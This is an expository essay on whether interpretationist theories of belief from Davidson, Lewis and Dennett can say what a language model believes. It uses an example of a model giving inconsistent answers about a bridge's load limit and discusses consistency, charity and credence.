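# Does consistency make a machine's beliefs? Interpretationism and belief attribution to language models

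## What are we asking when we ask whether a language model believes something?

Interpretationism is the view in the philosophy of mind that, roughly, a system has whatever beliefs the best interpretation of its behavior assigns to it. Its two most prominent defenders were Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. An interpretation, also called an attribution, is a complete assignment of beliefs, and usually desires, to the system. Interpreters make sense of behavior partly by finding consistent beliefs behind it, so for interpretationists, consistency is part of what it is to have beliefs. The view is decades older than large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which produce text by predicting it one piece at a time. It matters to people who study these models because they often want to know what a model believes, and several of their methods involve looking for answers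 or internal states that agree with one another.

Suppose a trucking company uses a language model to answer questions and plan deliveries. One employee asks whether the bridge at Harrow Mill can carry a twenty-ton truck, and the model answers yes. In a separate conversation, a colleague asks whether a twenty-ton truck is too heavy for that bridge, and the model again answers yes. A dispatcher then asks for a route for a twenty-ton truck, and the model plans one that crosses the bridge. Does the model believe the bridge can carry the truck?

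### Belief, assertion and credence

In ordinary English, "I believe so" often signals doubt, but philosophers use "believe" more broadly. In *Belief*, Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) define belief as the attitude we have when we regard something as true, and their examples range from 2 + 2 = 4 to the existence of God. One can believe something without thinking about it at the time.

Assertion, unlike belief, is an act performed with words. People assert things they do not believe when they lie or read from a script, and they believe things they never assert. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong but keeps quiet.

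With a language model, we can also doubt whether any belief lies behind the words at all. Some skeptics hold that next-word prediction fully explains a model's apparent assertions, leaving nothing for belief to explain. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues reply in *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) that an explanation by prediction need not compete with one by belief. Most people accept that a human action can have both a neurophysiological and a psychological explanation, and a skeptic who denies this for models needs to give a reason for the difference. This reply seems right, but it only answers an objection. It does not show that any particular yes expresses a belief, and in the bridge case we cannot take both yeses at face value unless the model believes a contradiction.

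Belief also comes in degrees. A credence is a degree of belief from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), and the standard way to interpret it is through betting. Someone who thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed has a credence of 0.75 that it is open, and should pay at most $0.75 for a ticket worth $1 if it is open and nothing if it is closed. A high credence is not always enough for outright belief. The holder of one ticket in a fair lottery may have a credence of 0.9999 that it will lose and still regard the matter as open, while she believes outright, with less confidence, that her son is at school. So a researcher who obtains a credence of 0.7 for the bridge still has to decide whether that amounts to believing that the bridge will hold.

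### How a language model produces an answer

A language model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for computing with them. The user supplies some text, called a prompt. The program splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a series of computations called layers. The numbers that the layers produce are the model's activations. The activations depend on the prompt, but the weights do not.

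The computation ends with a probability for every possible next token. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give the example of the prompt "New Orleans is in", after which a good model assigns a high probability to "Louisiana" and a low one to "banana". The program picks a token, typically by a random draw weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. An answer is therefore a sample, and the same question about the bridge, asked twenty times, might get seventeen yeses and three noes. Each conversation starts from the same weights, with no memory of earlier ones unless developers add it, so the model in the bridge case did not change its mind between the two employees' questions.

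Developers set the weights in two stages. In pretraining, they give the model the beginning of a passage, compare its prediction with the actual next token, adjust the weights slightly to make that token more probable, and repeat this over an enormous amount of text. Fine-tuning is further training that, among other things, turns a predictor of text into an assistant. In one common form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers and developers adjust the weights to make highly rated answers more likely.

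### Two accounts of what makes something a belief

This training leaves a great deal of information in the weights, but carrying information is not enough for belief. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) points out that we can learn about the world from a dictionary, and about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow, although neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) uses the name bibliotechnism for the idea that language models are the same general sort of technology as photocopiers and printing presses, which transmit information and cannot create new content. Anyone who thinks that models have beliefs has to explain what they have that a dictionary lacks.

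Representationalists look for belief inside the system. On their account, to believe that garden snails are hermaphrodites is to have an internal representation with that content, which the believer can use in reasoning and planning and which helps to cause what she says and does. Jerry Fodor, the best-known representationalist, took these representations to be sentences in an inner "language of thought". In the bridge case, a representationalist would ask whether some internal state of the model represents the bridge as strong enough, and whether the model used that state to produce the route. Such a state could exist even if the model's answers were inconsistent.

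Interpretationists look to a system's pattern of behavior to decide what it believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the appeal of this with an alien called Rudolfo, who steps out of a spacecraft, becomes a tax lawyer and a football fan, and behaves in every way like his neighbors. Nobody knows his inner constitution, yet it seems natural to say he believes a field goal is worth three points. Davidson, Dennett and David Lewis each had their own arguments for a view of this kind, and Curry, a present-day defender, holds that to believe is to be "aptly interpretable as believing". *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) starts from a fuller definition by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions sufficiently well. Consistency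 enters this definition through the hypothesis that the system is rational.

The choice between the two accounts seldom makes a practical difference for humans, who have both rich behavior and, presumably, rich inner representations. It may make one for models, so Goldstein and Levinstein investigate internal representations and dispositions to act separately in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*. The philosopher David Chalmers offers a way to postpone the dispute in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. He says a system has "quasi-beliefs" if its behavior is interpretable as that of a believer, whatever real belief may require. The term is useful for getting on with other work, but it does not help with the bridge, because an interpreter still has to decide which of two incompatible things the model quasi-believes.

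### Looking for beliefs in answers and in activations

Elicitation is any procedure meant to bring out what a model believes or knows. It can test whether one model believes one claim, or it can cover far more. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes "thought logging", a running record of as many of an AI system's beliefs, desires and similar attitudes as possible. In either case, researchers have two kinds of evidence, the model's answers and its activations.

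With people, answers can be made to count by attaching money to them. Suppose an experimenter asks for a credence x in some claim and pays 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. A person whose real credence is p then expects to receive

1 − p(1 − x)² − (1 − p)x²

dollars, and this is largest when x = p. With a real credence of 0.75, an honest report earns about 81 cents on average, while an exaggerated report of 1 earns 75 cents. Economists call this a strictly proper scoring rule. It does little for a language model, as Herrmann and Levinstein observe, because the model cannot receive the payment and there is no clear reason to think it would care about money if it could.

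They concluded in 2024 that behavior alone was not enough to justify attributing beliefs to models. That now looks too pessimistic, at least for the strongest systems. Smolin and Wilder gave each model 16 different requests about each case, some for probabilities and some for decisions, and treated belief as a single hidden number that every response reflects with some noise. For the most capable models, the number they inferred from some responses predicted the others well. The design also lets us describe a mismatch between what a model says and what it does in terms of credence. If a model gives an event a 60% probability but turns down a bet on it at 2:1 odds, its decision conflicts with its stated credence, because the bet is worth taking at any credence above one third.

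The other kind of evidence comes from probes. A probe is a small, separate classifier that researchers train to detect some property of the input from the model's activations. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to inferring from a brain scan alone whether a person takes a claim to be true or false. Researchers usually train a probe on sentences whose truth they already know, so it may learn to detect something that merely correlates with truth in those sentences. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" to their tests of one published set of probes, accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

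This reliance on known answers is a serious limitation, since we often most want to know what a model believes when nobody has the answer. Consistency can be checked even then. A coherent believer's credences in a claim and in its negation add up to 1, and rewording the claim leaves them unchanged. If a model's credence is 0.9 that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even and 0.8 that it is odd, we can tell that something is wrong without counting the stars. In the same way, the trucking company can see that its model's answers conflict without load-testing the bridge. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) already treated this sort of consistency, whether a model's answers respect what its other answers entail, as one mark of a system with beliefs. Later methods go further and search for a signal in the activations that behaves consistently, or for the most coherent set of answers.

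Consistency alone cannot single out belief. Herrmann and Levinstein note that a signal inside the model that tracked what most Westerners believe would pass much the same tests.

### Detecting, defining and creating a belief

Suppose the company's engineers ask the model the bridge question in two hundred wordings, give it a batch of routing tasks, and adopt whichever verdict leaves the fewest contradictions. They conclude that the model believes the bridge can carry the truck. They might have done at least three different things.

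The engineers might have detected a belief. If so, the model believed all along that the bridge was strong enough, and its stray yes to "too heavy" had some other cause, perhaps a tendency to answer yes to questions of that shape. Grzankowski and colleagues discuss a similar failure. Models have had trouble counting the letter r in "strawberry", usually because the word reaches them as a few multi-letter tokens, so the mistake is weak evidence about their ability to reason. If the engineers were detecting a belief, their test could also have been wrong, as a thermometer can be, because there was already a fact about what the model believed before they tested it.

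The engineers might instead have defined what the model believes. If a model's beliefs are just what the best attribution assigns to it, and freedom from contradiction is part of what makes an attribution best, then there was no further fact for the engineers to measure. They could still have made a mistake by collecting too little behavior or by applying the wrong standard of "best". But much depends on that standard. An interpreter who gives great weight to routes and one who counts only answers to questions could attribute opposite beliefs to the same model, and it is not obvious what would make one of them right.

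The remaining possibility is that the engineers created the belief. This is clearest if they go on to fine-tune the model until it gives the same verdict in every wording. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the new model's consistency is poor evidence about what the old one believed. Hofweber and colleagues argue that fine-tuning can even turn states that were not beliefs into beliefs. They start from the idea that truth is the standard of correctness for belief, so a false belief is defective simply because it is false, unlike a false daydream. Pretraining selects internal states for how well they help to predict text, so truth is not the standard for those states. Once people reward truthful answers, truth can become their standard. This argument does not automatically extend from training for truthfulness to training for consistency, since a model's answers can be consistent and false.

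A model may sometimes form new beliefs without further training. Smolin and Wilder let models reason for a while, split the conversation into several independent continuations, and compared the beliefs they inferred from each. They found that a model's beliefs shift meaningfully as it reasons. A long question that prompts long deliberation may therefore lead a model to a view it did not have when the conversation began.

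The engineers' verdict may also be wrong because the model had no settled view. It may hold contradictory beliefs, in which case it is irrational in the way a person can be. It may be what Hofweber and colleagues call arational, meaning that standards of rationality do not apply to it, just as they do not apply to a toaster. Or it may be in one of the "in-between" states that Schwitzgebel (2000) describes in people in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, where it is not quite right to say either that someone has a belief or that they lack it.

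Several attributions fit the two answers and the route. Philosophers distinguish two ways this can happen. In underdetermination, the available evidence does not settle which attribution is right. For example, there is a fact about how many hairs Julius Caesar had on the morning he died, but no surviving evidence settles the number. In indeterminacy, no fact makes one of the best attributions right and the others wrong. On most views, there is no fact about the exact day Caesar became bald, so even perfect records would not settle it.

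With only three outputs, the bridge case is certainly underdetermined, and the engineers can reasonably ask more questions. Whether it is also indeterminate depends partly on what belief is. If two attributions fit all the model's behavior equally well, a representationalist could treat the tie as a gap in the evidence and look for the answer in the activations. Davidson and Dennett both accepted that in at least some cases incompatible interpretations may be equally good, with no fact about which is correct. For an interpretationist of their kind, if the tie survived every question and task anyone could put to the model, there would be no hidden belief about the bridge to find.

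## How do Davidson, Lewis and Dennett get beliefs out of behavior?

Interpretationists hold that a system's beliefs are the ones the best interpretation assigns to it, so they have to explain what an interpreter may start from and what makes one interpretation better than another. Davidson, Lewis and Dennett tried to do this in essays published between 1973 and 1991, each imagining a different interpreter. Davidson's listens to a stranger whose language she does not know, Lewis's knows every physical fact about one man, and Dennett's only wants to predict what some object will do next.

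### Davidson and the unknown speaker

Davidson used the term radical interpretation for working out a speaker's beliefs and meanings together, from behavior and circumstances alone. He described it in a 1973 essay with that title, building on W. V. Quine's earlier thought experiment about translating a wholly unfamiliar language. The task is hard because belief and meaning depend on each other. If we knew what a speaker's words meant, we could learn her beliefs from the sentences she accepts, and if we knew her beliefs, we could work out what those sentences mean. At the outset we know neither. In *Belief and the Basis of Meaning*, Davidson (1974) did not allow the interpreter any detailed knowledge of the speaker's beliefs and intentions, so the interpreter has to specify some of the beliefs while interpreting the words.

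Davidson allows the interpreter to know which sentences the speaker holds true, and when. She can often recognize that a speaker holds a sentence true before she understands the sentence. But holding a sentence true is already a mental state, so Davidson does not claim to build beliefs out of purely physical facts.

Suppose Ines is staying with Tomo, whose language nobody has described. She notices that he holds "sel tavi" true on wet mornings and denies it on dry ones. Perhaps "sel tavi" means that it is raining, and Tomo believes on wet mornings that it is raining. Or perhaps it means that the weather is dry, and Tomo believes that the weather is dry whenever it rains. Both pairs of belief and meaning fit what he says on every wet morning.

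Ines chooses the rain reading because she follows the principle of charity, the rule that an interpreter should make the interpreted system largely consistent and, in the interpreter's view, largely right. The rule does not require her to make Tomo right every time. One clear morning a neighbor cleans his roof with a hose, water runs down Tomo's window, and Tomo says "sel tavi". Ines could switch to "water is falling outside", which would make him right every time so far. But when Tomo goes out and sees the hose, he takes the sentence back, although the water is still falling. Ines therefore does better to keep the rain reading and attribute one false belief, which the wet window explains.

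Davidson's interpreter relies on consistency even earlier. She fits her own logic onto the stranger's language before she turns to sentences like "sel tavi", which speakers accept or deny depending on their surroundings. Suppose Tomo sometimes puts "mu" in front of a sentence, and never holds both "sel tavi" and "mu sel tavi" true. Ines takes "mu" to mean "not". If he often held both true, she would suspect that "mu" meant something else, perhaps "people say that", well before she concluded that he believed contradictions. Ines relied on Tomo's respect for simple logic to translate "mu", so she cannot report it as a discovery about him.

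Charity is therefore not optional for an interpreter. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, describe it as a constitutive element of interpretation and as Davidson's way out of the circle of belief and meaning. He needed "a method for holding one factor steady while the other is studied". Ines holds belief steady by assuming that Tomo mostly believes what is in front of him, and can then study what his words mean.

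Davidson found a model for this in decision theory, the mathematical theory of rational choice. What a person chooses depends both on how likely she thinks various outcomes are and on how much she values them, so a single choice reveals neither. Frank Ramsey had shown in the 1920s how to separate the two. Suppose Mara prefers tea to coffee, and we offer her two bets on some event that she does not otherwise care about. One pays tea if the event happens and coffee if it does not, and the other pays the reverse. Let p be her credence in the event, and let t and c be the values she puts on tea and coffee. If she does not mind which bet she gets, and she chooses by expected value, then

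pt + (1 − p)c = pc + (1 − p)t,

which simplifies to (2p − 1)(t − c) = 0. Since she prefers tea, t is not equal to c, and p must be 1/2. With that one credence fixed, we can use bets on the same event to compare the values she puts on other things, and then use those values to work out her other credences. All of this presupposes that her choices hang together. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to milk and milk to tea has no values for the equations to recover.

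A belief also depends on the beliefs around it, a doctrine known as holism. Davidson's *Thought and Talk* (1975) discusses Norman Malcolm's dog, which chases a squirrel and barks at the wrong tree. If the dog believes nothing else about trees, it is hard to see why we should say it believes the squirrel is up that tree, and not up a tall thing or in a place where squirrels go. Davidson held that nothing can be the subject of a belief, true or false, unless the believer has endless true beliefs about it. Even a mistaken belief needs this background, so Ines could say that Tomo was wrong about the rain only because he was right about windows and water.

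On Davidson's view, therefore, nothing can have just one belief. A lamp that turns green when a light truck approaches the bridge at Harrow Mill does not believe that the bridge will hold, because nothing else it does could make the belief about a bridge. Davidson also drew a stronger conclusion, that only a creature able to interpret the speech of others can have beliefs. He argued that a believer must understand that it could be mistaken, and that only communication gives us that idea. One can accept the holism and reject this stronger conclusion, as people who think dogs have beliefs probably would.

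### Lewis and the physical facts

Lewis's *Radical Interpretation* (1974) uses Davidson's title but poses a different problem. Lewis imagines that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, including his history, every particle in him, and how he would have moved in different surroundings. From these facts, which Lewis labels P, we have to work out Karl's beliefs and desires, both as we would express them and as Karl would, and the meanings of Karl's sentences.

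Lewis's question about Karl's beliefs is "how do the facts determine these facts?", not how we might find them out, so it doesn't matter that nobody could ever possess P. He uses the all-knowing interpreter to dramatize this question. He assumes that P settles whatever there is to settle, so two physically identical Karls could not differ in their beliefs.

Physical facts yield beliefs only with the help of some constraints, which Lewis takes from our common-sense theory of persons. By this he means a mass of platitudes about how beliefs, desires, words, evidence and actions normally fit together. On his account the platitudes help to define belief, since nothing counts as a person's system of beliefs unless it more or less conforms to them. He proposes six principles:

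- Charity: Karl should believe what he ought to believe and desire what he ought to desire.
- Rationalization: Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. In decision-theoretic terms, what he actually does should have had the highest expected utility among his options.
- Truthfulness: Karl should have the attitudes of someone who takes part in a convention of speaking truthfully. If "Ionlay!" means that a lion is present, he should want not to say it when there is no lion, and should believe there is one when he hears others say it.
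- Generativity: a finite and preferably simple set of rules should give the meanings of Karl's sentences.
- Manifestation: unless Karl has a reason for deception or secrecy, his beliefs should normally show in what he is disposed to say.
- The triangle principle: Karl's beliefs and desires should be the same whether we express them in his language or in ours.

Lewis warns that some of these may be redundant and that he may have missed others. The demand for coherence comes mainly from rationalization, because we can compare the expected utilities of Karl's options only if the beliefs and desires we ascribe to him are coherent enough.

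Lewis's charity differs from the version he quotes from Davidson, who wanted a theory that finds the speaker "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good". Applied crudely, Davidson's version would have us ascribe our own beliefs to Karl wherever the other constraints allow. Suppose a flood destroyed a bridge last night. We have seen the wreckage, but Karl, who lives ten miles away, drove across the bridge yesterday and has heard nothing since. On the crude version, we would credit him with the true belief that the bridge is gone until something he does counts against it. Lewis would credit him from the start with the false belief that it is standing, because we would have made the same mistake with his evidence.

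Lewis asks for one method of learning from experience that would lead from our evidence to roughly our beliefs, and from Karl's evidence to roughly Karl's. Likewise, a common set of basic values should yield roughly our desires when combined with our beliefs, and roughly Karl's when combined with his. The match can only be approximate because upbringing may have changed how Karl learns or what he likes. For example, he may have learned to like raw eel.

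Davidson's interpreter can also attribute errors that she can explain, as Ines did with the hose, so the difference is limited. But Lewis puts the believer's evidence into the principle of charity itself, which matters when we apply it to a language model. A model's training text and prompt are the nearest thing it has to a history of evidence. If all the training text predates the flood and the prompt does not mention the flood, Lewis's charity favors attributing to the model the belief that the bridge is still there.

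Davidson and Lewis also disagreed about the order of work. Davidson started from the sentences a speaker holds true and worked out belief and meaning together. Lewis thought this gave too much weight to language and too little to what people do. He preferred to find Karl's beliefs and desires first, treating speech as more behavior to rationalize, and to assign meanings afterwards. If that proved impossible, his all-knowing interpreter could still test every complete solution against the six principles.

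Lewis later decided that it was a mistake to interpret Karl on his own. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), he compares Karl to a Texas Instruments 58C calculator. Suppose that a certain hardware state in these calculators counts as having 6099241494 stored in register 17 because of the work that state normally does. A defective 58C can be in that state even though the state does not do its normal work there, and we would still say that it has the number stored. In the same way, Karl may believe himself a fool because he is in the state that amounts to that belief in human beings generally, even if the best interpretation of Karl alone would leave the belief out. The correct scheme of interpretation is the one that does best for his whole kind. An individual's own behavior therefore does not settle what he believes, which makes Lewis's view less behavioral than the usual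 summaries of interpretationism suggest.

### Dennett's three stances

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, distinguishes three strategies for predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we work out what a thing is made of and what is acting on it, then apply the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume it will behave as designed. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains springs or silicon chips. The prediction fails if the clock is broken or if someone has pumped it full of liquid helium, and then we have to return to the physical stance.

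When we take the intentional stance toward something, we treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. We work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and which desires it ought to have. We then predict that it will act to further its goals in light of its beliefs. Someone who knows only the rules and aims of chess can predict in this way that a player, whether a person or a computer, will not leave a knight undefended.

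Dennett's rule for attributing beliefs resembles Davidson's charity. He thinks we should credit a system with believing all the truths relevant to its interests that its experience has made available. False beliefs need a special explanation, which consists mostly of true beliefs. For example, a man who wrongly believes there is a snake on the barstool also believes, rightly, that he is in a bar and that he seems to see a snake. Dennett's interpreter also begins by assuming that the system is perfectly rational, so that it believes everything its beliefs imply and never believes a contradiction. She then relaxes this assumption only as far as the system's circumstances and behavior require.

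Dennett claims that being a true believer is nothing more than being a system whose behavior this strategy predicts reliably and in quantity. On his view, to really believe something is to have that belief in the interpretation that best predicts one's behavior.

Dennett's test for belief seems far too generous, because a lectern behaves exactly like a rational agent that believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants to stay there. Dennett replies that we already knew the lectern would do nothing and chose its beliefs and desires to fit, so the interpretation gives us no new predictive power. This reply rules out the lectern but still counts thermostats and clams as believers, since attributing beliefs and desires to them does help a little in predicting their behavior.

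Robert Nozick suggested a harder case, in which Martians are so good at physics that they can predict everything we do, particle by particle, without ever thinking of us as believers. If having beliefs means being predictable from the intentional stance, it may seem that we have beliefs only for observers as limited as ourselves. Dennett answers that the Martians could predict the exact finger movements with which a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, but would miss a real pattern unless they saw that countless other movements, by countless other people, would have had the same effect on the market. He says that we can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but that its success or failure would be an objective matter.

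Dennett's Martian argument is persuasive about patterns, but it does less to show that being part of such a pattern is all there is to believing. Representationalists can accept everything he says about the stockbroker and still ask what produced the order. Part of his answer is that a system must be internally complex to produce rich patterns. If a simple thermostat's control mechanism were connected to a water tank, the state we called "believing the room is too cold" would concern the water level instead. If the device could also recognize shivering people by sight, knew enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and had to buy its own fuel, its insides would have to be much more complicated, and it would be much harder to find anything else its states could be about. Dennett thinks there is no particular moment at which such a device starts to have real beliefs, and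 that a thermostat and a person differ only in degree, though enormously.

### When is a pattern real?

Ten years later, in *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) tried to say exactly what it takes for a pattern to exist. He printed six frames, labeled A to F, each made of ten rows of ninety dots. A program generated them all from one design, in which ten black dots alternate with ten white ones along each row to make five black bars. It then added varying amounts of noise, making some dots the wrong color. The bars are nearly perfect in frame D, ragged but visible in A, B, C and E, and invisible in F.

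Dennett uses compression to test whether a pattern is real. We can always transmit a frame by listing the color of every dot, which takes 900 bits. If a shorter message would let the receiver reconstruct the frame exactly, the frame contains a real pattern. For frame D the message could be "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for the following dots". A frame of pure noise has no description shorter than the full list, and mathematicians use the same idea to define randomness.

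Dennett does not calculate the lengths, but we can estimate them. If the noise flips each dot independently with probability n, recording which dots it flipped takes at least 900 × H(n) bits on average, where H(n) = −n log₂ n − (1 − n) log₂(1 − n).

| Frame | Noise | Least bits to record the noise |
|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | about 73 |
| B | 10% | about 422 |
| A and C | 25% | about 730 |
| E | 33% | about 823 |
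| F | 50% | 900 |

We have to add a short description of the bars to each figure. This reduces the saving in frame E, which was only 77 bits, and frame F has no saving to begin with. The program did start from bars when it made F, but Dennett doubts that we should speak of a pattern there, because he thinks a pattern is by definition something an observer could recognize.

Finding an efficient description may take ingenuity. Giving the position of one dot out of 900 takes about 10 bits, so listing the roughly 225 exceptions in frame A would take about 2,250 bits, far more than the 900 needed for the whole image. A cleverer code takes fewer than 900. Dennett allows for this by requiring only that a more efficient description exists, whether or not anyone can find it.

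Dennett uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off, to get from dots to beliefs. At every step, a cell with exactly two "on" neighbors stays as it is, a cell with exactly three is on, and every other cell is off. Some arrangements of cells can act as general-purpose computers, and Dennett imagines an enormous one that plays chess against itself. We could predict its future by calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps, or we could work out White's best move and look for the cells that stand for it. The second method takes far less computation but is sometimes wrong, since the program may play badly or stray cells may break the machine. Dennett thinks beliefs are patterns of this kind in people's behavior, with lapses and contradictions as noise.

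This would allow a language model to contradict itself occasionally and still have beliefs. If a model says the bridge is strong enough in seventeen answers out of twenty, we might treat the other three as noise, like the stray dots in frame A. But the compression test is easy to pass. The answers could show the same regularity if the model had only a habit of saying yes and no belief about the bridge.

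The test also does not show how a pattern came about. Dennett made a second set of images by almost the opposite process, starting from blurred clusters of dots and repeatedly applying a rule that sharpened the contrast until edges appeared. The results look much like the original bars, although no clean set of bars existed earlier in the process. Fodor thought that the orderliness of our beliefs must reflect equally orderly sentences in the brain. Dennett thought some version of that hypothesis was likely, but he denied that the order in our behavior proves it.

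### Is there a fact for the interpreter to find?

All three philosophers think that what someone believes depends on the standards of interpretation, but not on anyone's opinion about it. Actual interpreters can therefore be wrong. For example, Ines might have left before the neighbor got out his hose. But all three deny, in different ways, that an ideal interpreter who had all the evidence and followed the right principles could still be wrong.

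Lewis comes closest to ordinary realism. His theory doesn't need an actual interpreter, because the physical facts fix Karl's beliefs whether or not anyone is interpreting him. He also thinks the best scheme should identify beliefs with physical states, which gives them a place inside the believer that a representationalist could recognize. Yet he calls the best scheme "ipso facto correct", so there is no further fact it could get wrong. Dennett describes belief as perfectly objective but discernible only from the intentional stance, and he calls his position "mild realism". Davidson's theory is harder to separate from the interpreter, because he holds that having beliefs at all involves being able to interpret others. He later wrote that what a fully informed interpreter could learn about a speaker's beliefs is all there is to learn.

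The three philosophers differ most clearly on cases where two interpretations are equally good. Davidson compared such interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which assign different numbers to the same temperature. Dennett thought this comparison understated the problem, because two good interpretations might even predict different behavior. Lewis accepted that there can be several answers when no solution fits all the constraints and different compromises are equally good. But he refused to believe that there could be two perfect solutions. He said that a proof that the constraints allowed them would show that we had not yet found all the constraints.

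Present-day interpretationists have inherited parts of each view. Goldstein and Lederman's (2025) definition of belief combines Lewis's principle of rationalization with Dennett's test of predictive success, and it does not require the system to interpret anyone's speech. It also requires only a hypothesis that predicts the system's actions sufficiently well, whereas Lewis and Dennett require the best one. As it stands, two incompatible hypotheses could both meet the standard, and the system would then have both sets of beliefs. Lewis considered a similar problem, in which several schemes tie for best. We could say that Karl has every attitude that any of the tied schemes assigns to him, which Lewis called the more daring option, or, more cautiously, only those on which they all agree. If two tied schemes disagreed about whether a model believes the bridge can carry the truck, the cautious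 option would leave the model with no belief about it either way.

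## Is consistency part of what belief is?

Davidson, Lewis and Dennett all tell interpreters to look for consistency. But someone who says that consistency is part of belief could be making any of three claims:

- Precondition: a system must be consistent to some degree to have any beliefs at all.
- Guide: when two attributions fit a system's behavior about equally well, the one that makes the system more consistent is better.
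- Norm: believers ought to be consistent, and someone who holds contradictory beliefs has gone wrong somehow.

One can accept some of these claims without the others. A representationalist like Fodor could accept the norm claim but reject the precondition claim, by saying that a man has two contradictory sentences stored in his head, that both are his beliefs, and that he ought to give one up. The representationalist could also accept the guide claim as practical advice, simply because most people are fairly consistent. Interpretationists make the stronger claim that an attribution is correct partly because it makes the system consistent.

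### Where Davidson and Dennett stand

Davidson accepts all three claims. He bases the precondition claim on holism. Suppose Ines credits Tomo with the belief that it is raining, and also with the beliefs that rain is dry, that rain is not dry, that it falls from clouds and that it never falls. Each contradiction leaves her with less reason to say that any of these beliefs is about rain. He defends the guide claim by arguing that she could not have begun interpreting Tomo without relying on consistency, since she used his respect for logic to translate "mu". Davidson also connects the norm claim to the precondition claim. In *Problems of Rationality* (2004), irrationality needs explaining only when someone violates her own standards. Anything with beliefs already has such standards, because it could not have beliefs without mostly living up to them.

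Dennett accepts the precondition claim because contradictions undermine predictions. If a driver believes a bridge will hold, we expect her to cross it, and if she believes it will collapse, we expect her to turn back. If we attribute both beliefs to her, we can't predict what she will do. Since Dennett thinks being a believer consists in being predictable in this way, a system with contradictions everywhere would have no beliefs. He also holds a strong form of the guide claim, because his interpreter begins by assuming there are no contradictions. He uses the idea of what a believer ought to think mainly to instruct the interpreter, and says less about why the believer herself should be consistent.

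Dennett's argument supports only a modest consistency requirement for belief. We can still predict where the driver will have lunch even though her beliefs about the bridge contradict each other.

### The preface and the bank teller

People are often inconsistent, and sometimes they seem right to be. In 1965 the philosopher David Makinson described the preface paradox. Suppose a historian has written a book that makes 300 claims, each of which she has checked and believes. She also knows that every comparable book has contained mistakes, so she writes in the preface that some surely remain. Her 300 beliefs about history and her belief about the book cannot all be true. Yet it would be arrogant to delete the preface, and she has no reason to withdraw any particular claim.

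Her credences may be perfectly coherent. If her credence in each claim is 0.99, and she treats the claims as independent, her credence that all of them are true should be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05. She should then be about 95% confident that the book contains a mistake. The contradiction appears only when we describe her in terms of outright belief. The paradox is therefore a problem for a norm that forbids every inconsistent set of outright beliefs, but not for a norm of coherent credences. It is a problem for the precondition claim only if that claim requires perfect consistency, since nobody doubts that the historian has beliefs.

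Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found a less excusable kind of inconsistency in a 1983 study. They described Linda, a single, outspoken and very bright 31-year-old who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice, and asked students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the feminist bank teller, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

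A charitable interpreter might make the students' answers consistent by supposing that they took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman tested this by changing the first option to say that Linda was a bank teller whether or not she was active in the movement. More than half of the students still got it wrong, so an interpreter should probably attribute a mistake to them. But as Grzankowski and colleagues point out, nobody takes the conjunction fallacy to show that people cannot judge the probability of conjunctions. The usual explanation is that people rely on a mental shortcut in some contexts.

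### How much inconsistency can a believer have?

Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, argued that philosophers had considered only two extreme theories of belief. In the first, a person believes exactly the statements she would affirm. This allows any number of contradictions, so knowing what someone believes would tell us almost nothing about what she will do. In the second, a believer removes every inconsistency in her beliefs, which no human being could manage. Since we do predict one another's behavior by attributing beliefs, Cherniak concluded that our actual standard must lie in between. Someone with beliefs would eliminate some of the inconsistencies that arose among them, but not necessarily all.

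Perfect consistency is out of reach even for a careful thinker, because checking for it can take too long. The most direct way to check whether 100 simple claims can all be true together is to go through every combination of true and false. There are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, so a computer that checked a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years. Cleverer methods exist, but nobody knows one that is fast in every case. Cherniak adds that it would be irrational for a person even to try to be perfectly consistent, since she has better uses for her time.

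Dennett had asked what could fix a standard lower than perfection. Cherniak answers that the particular believer's psychology fixes it, including which inferences she finds hard and which of her beliefs come to mind together. Suppose a man believes that his landlord will be angry if he plays the trumpet, and he knows he is playing it. If he has both thoughts in mind and cannot conclude that his landlord will be angry, something is badly wrong. The failure is less serious if he never thinks of the landlord. The trucking company's model contradicts itself in separate conversations, which by this standard counts less against its being a believer than contradicting itself within one answer would.

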